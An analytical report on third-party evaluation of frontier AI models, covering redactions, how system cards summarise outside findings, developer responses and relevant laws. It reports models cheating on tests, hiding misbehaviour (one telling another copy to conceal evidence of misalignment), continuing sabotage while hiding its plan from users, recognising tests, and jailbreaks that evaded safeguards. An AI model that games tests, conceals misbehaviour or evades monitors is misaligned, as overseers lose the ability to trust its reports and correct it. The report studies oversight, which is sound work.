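If the institute admitted its mistake, critics would have a reason to discount its most striking finding. METR, by contrast, was open about its uncertainty, but readers can't examine the evidence it considered most important.

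Real institutes have sometimes published much less. Their three reports in the *Audit Cards* sample contained nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Two had minimal information about access, and the third had none.

It can also be unclear which models an institute has tested. In a written answer of 3 December (*USA*, UK Parliament, 2026), the Foreign Office said that the UK institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. The answer did not list the models or the findings. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British institute. If an institute publishes nothing about a model, the public can't tell whether it found no problem, found one and kept it private, or never had access to the model. A list of the models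 it tested, and of the requests that developers refused, would remove some of this uncertainty without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is most justified when publication would help someone misuse a model. Criminals can use a working attack method as soon as it is published, and most readers don't need it. An institute can report how often a model broke into a simulated network without explaining how it did so. Evaluators can usually leave out the dangerous details and still publish the result, so the risk of misuse rarely justifies withholding a whole report.

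Other security risks tend to shrink with time. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and published their report on 22 October 2026. The report covers weaknesses they found in the system as it stood on or before 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. The delay of about three months gave OpenAI time to act before the report became public.

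Security is also a reason to limit how many people hold unredacted copies. In May 2026, attackers tried and failed to reach METR's internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they saw nothing sensitive but called the episode a near miss.

Trade secrets are harder to judge. A developer that expects an evaluator to publish its research methods will not let the evaluator in, and Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's redactions as a condition of getting any report at all. Anthropic also argues that if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the methods that cause it could speed up every other developer. But this argument is strongest for the evidence the public most needs, because the more a discovery speeds up AI research, the more reason Anthropic has to hide it. Anthropic alone decides which passages to remove. Byrne wrote that the company's reasoning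 reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives another reason for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for outsiders simply to verify companies' claims. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Unlike an accountant, METR had no agreed rules to apply when it decided how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Other researchers might have read the removed evidence differently, and they are more likely to develop better methods if they can debate such evidence.

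Others could check the redacted evidence without its being published. A second evaluator, bound by the same duty of secrecy, could examine it and report whether it reached the same conclusions. Legislators could also read it in confidence, as Byrne has asked to do. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to obtain it by subpoena, a legal order that Anthropic could not simply decline.

Each redaction could also have an expiry date. A research method that gives Anthropic an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and the company would then lose little by letting METR publish the evidence. The two-year limit in OpenAI's contract would not allow this, because it exempts trade secrets, which Anthropic says it needs to protect.

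## Do developers cite outside evaluations and act on them?

A published finding may reach few customers unless the developer cites it, because customers mostly read the developer's own documents. It reduces a risk only if somebody acts on it.

### Outside work in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) lists every evaluation that developers cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, along with the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, an average of just over two per card, compared with nearly five run in-house.

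The same outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers. All twelve evaluations that METR labels as partnerships in its list of work cover models from just two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Using the same evaluators makes it easier to compare companies, but a weakness in one evaluator's method can then affect many cards. METR had difficulty measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, and could have the same problem with any developer's model that cheats.

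A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources pays for much of this outside work. Funding in a small field will always look somewhat concentrated, so the researchers compared it with what chance would produce and found it significantly more concentrated. For example, if 20 evaluators each picked one of ten donors at random, a single donor would almost never end up with 12 of them. If one did, something other than chance would have to explain it, though the reason could be harmless, such as only a few donors being interested in the subject.

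Developers sometimes fund the evaluators that help test their models. Some of the 32% may therefore not count as third-party work under stricter definitions, such as the one in the California report.

The researchers could trace only the links that evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer doesn't name an evaluator, nobody can look up who pays that evaluator. The count also doesn't measure effort, since an automated test that takes an afternoon can count the same as a month of expert attacks on a model's safeguards. System cards also leave out evaluations that developers ignored. In the invented example, Northgate never mentioned the nonprofit that found N1 would help a stalker, so that evaluation would be missing from the data. The 32% therefore describes only what developers chose to cite, and outsiders' share of all testing could be higher or lower.

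### Subjects that developers neglect

Outsiders have published a great deal on some subjects that developers barely mention. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 sources published later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers writing only about their own models, and 20 came from developers writing about both their own and other companies' models.

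The researchers looked at seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. For each subject they scored how much a report told its readers:

- 0: nothing
- 1: a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2: a concrete result with little explanation of the method
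- 3: enough detail to understand the result and put it in context

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. After adjusting for differences between providers and countries, the odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 106 times higher for third-party evaluations, depending on the subject.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because they got a zero for every subject they left out and outsiders apparently did not. An outside paper that studied only bias, and described its work perfectly, would have averaged 0.43 over all seven subjects. A third-party average of 2.64 is therefore possible only if the researchers left out the subjects that each outsider hadn't studied. Reuel and colleagues also limited the outside papers to peer-reviewed work, which tends to describe its methods in detail. So the gap shows that developers say little about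 these subjects, but it is weaker evidence that their tests are worse. The researchers did not judge the quality of anyone's tests.

Developers' average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Since Meta had published these details before, leaving them out later looks like a choice.

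Ten people who work for developers gave some of the reasons in interviews. One said that companies see the environment as "a touchy subject" and avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but their answers fit the pattern in the scores.

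Outside evaluators can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. They can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used or what the company paid its data labellers. Only 8% of developers' release reports contained anything about labour, and outsiders had published almost nothing on it either.

Reuel and colleagues did not count how often developers cite outside studies. They also left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. Readers have to compare a system card with the evaluator's own report to see how developers treat outside work on those dangers.

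### OpenAI's summary of METR's test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) links to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and summarises it in one paragraph, which OpenAI labels as its own summary.

| Subject | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | About 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating | No figures, but a statement that METR did not consider the result robust |
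| Amount of cheating | More than any public model METR had tested with the same software | "Unusually high" |
| Reasons for cheating | Prompts and the wording of tasks can affect the rate | Perhaps better instruction following and greater persistence |
| Fully automated AI research | The model would not enable it | The same |
| Concealment | The model concealed misbehaviour | Not mentioned |
| Future models | Fewer signs of misbehaviour could be a cause for concern | Not mentioned |
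| OpenAI's control over the text | OpenAI had to approve it and could have blocked some conclusions | Not mentioned |

OpenAI reported METR's main conclusion correctly and admitted that the central measurement had failed. It left out the figures, which is defensible because METR did not trust them and a reader might have remembered only one. But without the figures, readers can't see how far apart they were, and therefore how badly the measurement failed. The phrase "not robust" could describe a much smaller problem.

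The summary's omission of concealment matters more. METR wrote that in some of the incidents OpenAI had shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI discusses misaligned behaviour elsewhere in the card, but someone who read only the summary would think METR's concern was cheating on software tests.

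The most important omission is METR's warning about future models. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected so much bad behaviour, because a company that catches small problems would probably also catch a power-seeking model. If the next model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR added that nobody can settle this with an ordinary test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Without the warning, a reader who sees a lower rate of misbehaviour in OpenAI's next card is likely to take it simply as good news.

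OpenAI's summary also left out METR's praise of the company for extensively monitoring its internal use of models, sharing incidents, and not training against the model's chain of thought. The summary covers the capability test, which was METR's main task, and drops nearly everything METR wrote about alignment. Since the omissions include praise, they don't look like a simple attempt to remove criticism.

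OpenAI's explanation for the cheating is also weaker than it sounds. METR counted a strategy as cheating if it exploited a bug in the test or the task disallowed it. A model that follows instructions better should use disallowed strategies less often. Greater persistence is a more plausible cause, because a persistent model keeps trying after the permitted methods fail.

The two texts differ slightly on the evidence for the main conclusion. METR relied on benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and separately used the incident reports to comment on the model's conduct and OpenAI's ability to notice it. According to OpenAI, METR considered the benchmark scores and the incident reports for the main conclusion.

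Readers could also overestimate how much of OpenAI's own assessment METR had confirmed. OpenAI's safety framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical, and OpenAI states in the card that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reach High, the lower threshold. METR said only that the model did not meet the Critical threshold, so the claim about High depends on OpenAI's own tests.

### The UK institute's findings in the same card

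OpenAI reported the UK AI Security Institute's results more thoroughly. The institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol research tasks and found no confirmed case in which the model sabotaged safety research unprompted. When the institute placed the model in tasks where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it in about 1% of them. In 76% of those cases, the model planned the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't tell the user. OpenAI published these figures with the institute's caution that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and that the scenarios were limited. It even disclosed an embarrassing incident in which the model, given an impossible task, ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

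OpenAI also kept a caveat from Apollo Research. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. That could mean the new model recognises tests less often, or only that it mentions them less.

The difference in emphasis is greatest for the institute's attacks on the safeguards. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, and found some for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks didn't seem to make the model less capable, and some let it carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI says it most wants to block universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step will struggle.

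OpenAI reported all this on page 77 of an 80-page document. In the introduction's list of the six most important things to know, it wrote that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. It also wrote that it reproduces and fixes jailbreaks "so that gaps are addressed". The introduction doesn't mention that the institute had succeeded every time or that it expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. Both accounts may be accurate, but someone who read only the introduction would get a very different idea of how strong the safeguards are than someone who also read page 77.

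The card also contains in-house results that give a different impression from an outside evaluator's. In OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, 94.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were safe, down slightly from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio reported that the same model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts. These figures don't contradict each other, because the tests used different prompts and a response can be safe without being a refusal. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would not guess that a specialist evaluator had found the model well behind the best performers.

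### A single sentence about METR

Developers can also cite an outside evaluation so briefly that readers learn almost nothing about it. According to an unofficial copy of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded in its summary that the new model remained well below its human engineers at AI research and was improving at the expected rate. It added that external testing by METR "was consistent with this conclusion". METR's list of its model evaluation reports has no entry for either model, so readers have no listed report to check this statement against.

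A developer can accurately describe an outside review as "consistent with this conclusion" even when the reviewer raised substantial objections. That description would fit METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found weak reasoning in several places. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough, partly because the model could have recognised them. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

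### How often developers respond in public

A developer can cite a warning accurately and still do nothing about it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of action in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which came out in November 2026. The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard, and Casper also co-wrote *Audit Cards*, the proposal for fuller evaluation reports. They worked in stages:

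1. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.
2. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports.
3. They classified 211 of the findings as adverse. Each of these rested on empirical evidence, concerned a model or developer that a reader could identify, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' public safety frameworks.
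4. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, which 179 findings met.
5. They looked for a public response from the company to each of the 179.

Of the 179 findings, 25 had a response that was both specific and proportionate. No such response was found for the other 154 (86.0%). To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding.

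Using the developers' own frameworks to define a hazard was sensible, because a company can't easily dismiss a danger it has promised to watch for. But the count probably omits harms that the frameworks don't cover. OpenAI's framework, for instance, focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so a finding that a model discriminates against job applicants might not qualify, however strong the evidence.

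Governments did little more than companies. Casper and his co-authors found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), with binding action in only one case.

### Why a missing response doesn't prove inaction

Suppose a university reports that N1 helps people break into company networks. Northgate could react in several ways:

| What Northgate does | Is it a documented response? |
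|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Retrains N1 and tells nobody | No |
| Announces better cyber safeguards without mentioning the university | No |
| Announces a new filter and credits the university's report | Yes, if the filter is proportionate to the danger |

Northgate ignored the danger in only one of these cases, but three of them count as having no response. The 86% therefore doesn't measure the share of warnings that developers ignored. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%. If they had quietly fixed none, the figure would be 14%, and public evidence can't show which is closer to the truth.

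Developers have several reasons to fix a problem without crediting anyone. Describing the fix can help attackers get around it. Admitting that an outsider had warned the company could help someone suing it. The company's own staff may have found the fault earlier, so crediting the outsider would be misleading. Or the company may have been about to replace the model anyway. Developers had also had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 when the study appeared.

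The study may also have missed some of the best examples of developers acting on evaluations, because it drew on evaluators' reports. When an evaluator finds a fault before release and the developer fixes it, the only public account may be in the developer's system card. The study could therefore miss cases like the UK institute's jailbreaks, which OpenAI described. Faults that remain unfixed after release are more likely to appear in an evaluator's own report, which would make developers look less responsive than they are.

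Still, if a developer doesn't announce a fix, that is some evidence that it didn't make one. A company that fixes a dangerous fault can usually gain some goodwill by announcing it, and it can credit outside testers without explaining how their attacks worked, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5.6 card. An unannounced fix is also less useful, because the evaluator doesn't know to retest and customers don't know whether to keep taking their own precautions. The Belfer Center study supports its limited conclusion that there is little public evidence of developers responding consistently in ways that others can attribute and verify.

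One paper compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for giving evaluators access, answering their findings, fixing the faults and checking the fixes. Researchers now have to guess whether a developer that says nothing has acted on a finding. If developers had to answer, they would have to say when they had done nothing.

### Changes that developers credit to outsiders

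OpenAI has described several changes that it made after outside tests or reviews. Most of them concern GPT-5.6 and gpt-oss.

Four private organisations began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the date on the system card. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the AI monitor that blocks dangerous answers and immediately showed them how its filters had classified each attempt, information a real attacker would not have. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but its account of this testing does not name the organisations or give the number of jailbreaks they found.

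OpenAI gave more detail about a jailbreak from its own automated search than about the ones private testers found. The best universal jailbreak from that search succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark before OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and on none afterwards. Similar figures for the private testers' jailbreaks would have let readers judge those repairs too.

**Jailbreaks found by the UK institute.** In each round of testing, the institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and the institute attacked it again. An outsider's test of the improved system is better evidence than a company's statement that it has fixed something, but here it was also less comforting because the institute found new universal jailbreaks every time. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported.

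It is debatable whether that response was proportionate. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding them slow and costly. It can also point out that the institute had inside information about the safeguards, including the exact wording of the policies that the monitor applies, so an ordinary attacker would need longer than a few hours. An attacker would also have to avoid getting banned. But the card's passage on these tests gives no estimate of how much longer an attacker would need. And in OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material, compared with 94.8% for biology. Blocking the reported jailbreaks was clearly worthwhile, but the danger the institute was warning about remains if a skilled team can find another jailbreak in hours.

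OpenAI says that feedback from the outside reviewers of gpt-oss changed how it retrained the model to estimate the worst case. This was a change to a test and not to the model, but it may have mattered a great deal, because a developer that underestimates the worst case can't take the model back once people have downloaded it.

OpenAI is preparing for models that might help experts create new biological threats. It shared confidential scenarios with selected outsiders, and says this helped it develop six new tasks for testing its safeguards. In early results, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers used. Other outsiders can't assess the tasks because OpenAI considers the scenarios too dangerous to publish.

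These examples, like the repairs OpenAI says it made to its agent monitoring after METR and Redwood Research tested it, show that outside work changes at least one developer's practices. But the examples come from the developer itself, and companies are more likely to publicise advice they took than advice they rejected.

The changes are also limited. Outsiders led OpenAI to block particular attacks and improve particular tests, but OpenAI doesn't say in any of these accounts that an outside finding delayed a launch or kept a model off the market. In its 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but the clearest change it describes there is the one to the gpt-oss method. The 2025 cross-lab tests produced no published example of a change to a model.

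A developer may never need to delay a launch if outsiders test early enough for it to fix the faults in time. GPT-5.6 is a partial example. OpenAI says it dealt with everything the private testers had found, but it released the model even though the UK institute still expected to find more jailbreaks. OpenAI alone made that decision, which may have been right given its view that its models currently help defenders more than attackers.

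OpenAI's published answers to the gpt-oss reviewers are the best example of how to report decisions about outside findings. A similar list for GPT-5.6 could have included every serious outside finding, what OpenAI changed in response, and whether the evaluator had tested the change. METR's warning about future models would have been on that list, and OpenAI would have had to accept it, reject it, or explain why it was still undecided.

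## What do laws and official codes require?

California's SB 53, the main American law in force on the most advanced AI models, lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same wording. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. The European Union's code comes closest to requiring outside testing of the models themselves, but developers can choose not to sign it.

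### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to have a significant effect on the European market. The Act doesn't require outsiders to do these evaluations. The developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission can fine developers from August 2026. Signing the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one way for a developer to show that it complies, though according to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

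The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reported that the drafters had discussed dropping the requirement for outside evaluation, but the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, keeps it. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must assess at least four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of many people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, both the company's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model, with two exemptions to the outside testing.

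One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model the developer already knows well. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no change that would materially increase the risk. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of N1, the model from the invented company Northgate. But the older model can serve as the safe reference if it was on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025 and the developer has no reason to think its risks unacceptable, so outsiders may never have tested either model.

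The other exemption applies if the developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It can then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code doesn't specify how much to allow. A developer could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that its search had failed, though such a report is less believable now that several evaluators work regularly with leading developers.

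To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk and good information security, and agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. These qualifications include nothing about fees or shares, so they are less strict about money than the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1.

The Code is stronger on access. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time, computing power and engineering support. This includes, "as appropriate", access to the model's internals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer first judges what is appropriate, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels. The Code is more specific about time. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, whereas some evaluators have had less than a week.

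### An evaluation the public may not see

The Code is the clearest example of a rule that requires an outside evaluation but not its publication. The developer must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies, and explain how it decided to proceed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories need to publish summaries only when this is necessary to reduce risks, and models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* overstates this duty by saying that companies must publish the summaries. A published summary need only contain "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards.

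Suppose outside evaluators find that N1 can plan a serious cyberattack, and Northgate adds a filter before release. The AI Office would learn how Northgate justified the release, but the public might read only one sentence about cyber risks, or nothing.

Evaluators who test a model after its release have a better chance of publishing. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. A developer can't delay or block these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication might materially increase the danger. The Code's appendix on outside evaluation before release contains no such limit, although only those findings could still change the decision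 to release.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

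A company could probably satisfy SB 53's requirement on third-party evaluation by writing in its framework that it invites outsiders when its safety staff think they would help. If it instead promised that outsiders would test every new model for a month, breaking that promise would violate the law. This makes firm commitments enforceable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

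When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Northgate could write that two outside organisations spent three weeks testing N1 for cyber risks. It would not have to name them or publish their reports. If the tests were part of an assessment under Northgate's framework, the company would have to summarise the results, but it would write that summary itself.

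SB 53 bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Northgate could be breaking the law if it claimed that outsiders had found no serious danger when their report described one. It could redact trade secrets or security details, but it would have to describe what kind of material it had removed and why, as far as it safely could. This explanation resembles METR's redaction statements, except that the developer writes it and need not disclose whether a conclusion depended on the missing material.

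This part of the law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The nonprofit study that found N1 would help a stalker would fall outside it. Companies must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The state could therefore receive an outsider's findings about a company's internal AI agents without the public seeing them.

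New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" the same ten subjects, which leaves less room for vagueness about outside evaluators. The Act does not define independence or give evaluators any right of access. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

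As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but lawmakers removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's Department of Financial Services can still add reporting or publication requirements through regulations, so it might later ask for more detail about outside tests.

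### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

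The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains more specific terms than the other two states' laws:

- Independence: neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.
- Access: the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
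- Content: the auditor must describe its methods, the information it reviewed, its staff and any conflicts of interest.
- Publication: within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions".

The act doesn't define a financial interest. If the term means only shares, Accenture could audit Anthropic while helping other businesses deploy Claude. If it also covers income from that work, Accenture might have to choose between the two jobs. Like AEF-1's rule on control, the act doesn't cover stakes held by rivals.

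The larger limitation is that the auditor checks compliance with the act, not the safety of the models. Suppose Northgate's framework contains a weak test for cyberattacks, and Northgate runs it exactly as described. An auditor could find that Northgate had substantially complied without testing N1 at all. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists using third-party evaluators as a requirement for frameworks, but the act, like California's, only requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to using them. The audit is still worthwhile because someone will check whether Northgate keeps its promises. It is closer to what Brundage and colleagues call verification than to a test of whether a model is dangerous.

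Under the official text, the state receives a redacted version of the audit report, whereas Cooley writes that it receives the report. If the state asks for access to the report, the developer may redact that too. The audit provisions don't entitle the state to an unredacted copy, but the drafters evidently thought it might obtain one, because a separate clause protects any unredacted copy in its possession from public-records requests.

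### Licensing verification organisations

Several states have considered licensing the evaluators instead of, or as well as, regulating developers. An independent verification organisation is a body that a government has approved to judge whether an AI system meets set criteria. Lawmakers disagree about who should grant the approval and what a company should gain from being assessed. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the American laws and bills as of October 2026:

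- California's Government Operations Agency will designate the organisations. SB 813 became law in September 2026.
- Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection can select up to five for a trial under a law passed in May 2026.
- Virginia has ordered a study of whether they would be useful.
- Ohio's attorney general would license them under a bill introduced in December 2025.
- The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license them under a discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.
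- The federal Department of Commerce would license them under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER AI Act.

SB 813 is voluntary and, according to the California State Senate, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria and application rules. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows an organisation to accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. The state must consider whether the company controls the organisation. The law gives designated organisations no right of access to a model, and their annual reports to the state cover their methods, funding and governance, but not their findings. CIO Dive reported that California also passed a companion law, AB 1405, that creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence.

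According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its certified model injured someone, unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as banks did with credit ratings. Lawmakers dropped the presumption, and under the final law an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. Connecticut kept a milder incentive, giving verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

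The Great American Act would instead protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would prevent developers from suing an evaluator over an honest but damaging report, but it would also prevent people harmed by a model from suing an evaluator that had carelessly approved it.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend a levy, which none of the enacted laws adopts. They also want an arbitrator to make binding decisions in disputes over access, and a public statement of the result and limits of every evaluation. Under their proposal, if a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Under the laws that make assessment voluntary, a company can decline to be assessed.

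### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leading companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord may do more than any statute in the short run, because the companies don't have to wait for a regulator to write rules. But it is voluntary, so an evaluator that a company turns away can't sue for access, and the public has no legal right to the findings.

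Congress could replace the pledge with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required assessments by licensed organisations every six months. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, companies would need approval to release an advanced model, so the government could act on an evaluator's warning before the release.

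The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not depend on the company for future access, but the public would benefit directly only if the evaluators could publish their findings. Most of the measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028.

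Anthropic has also proposed a draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They object that this lets a developer's priorities determine which harms evaluators look for. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary bans, but evaluators can rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent.

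### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Must outsiders evaluate? | Independence | Access owed | What the public gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer signs, with two exemptions | Qualifications cover expertise, security and confidentiality, not money | Adequate access, usually for at least 20 business days | Summaries, when needed to reduce risks | In effect, voluntary |
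| California SB 53 | No | No rule | None | A summary of how far outsiders were involved | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No rule | None | The same as in California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois act | A yearly audit of compliance, but no model tests | No financial interest either way | All materials reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report | Audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Free of the client's control | None | The state's criteria, but no findings | Starts 1 January 2027, criteria due by 2028 |
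| White House Accord | Pledged | No legal test | No legal right | No legal duty | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER AI Act, July version | Yes, every six months | Federal licence | Not settled | Not settled | Since revised, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, by the government | Government evaluators | A place inside the company | Not settled | Discussion draft |

### Testing without an invitation

Most of these rules concern evaluators whom a developer has hired or given access. Researchers who test a model uninvited may have to break its terms of use, for example by trying to get it to explain a cyberattack. The developer could close their accounts or sue them. Researchers who expect this may avoid the test or keep the result private, and neither would appear in a count of published evaluations.

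A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who act in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers commit to two kinds. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. A university or another independent body could vet applicants to keep out criminals posing as researchers. Alternatively, developers could offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspended.

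Both commitments matter, because a researcher who isn't sued still can't finish a study if the company closes their account. But a company's promise binds only that company, so it can't stop a prosecutor, or a third party whose data the researcher exposed, from taking action.

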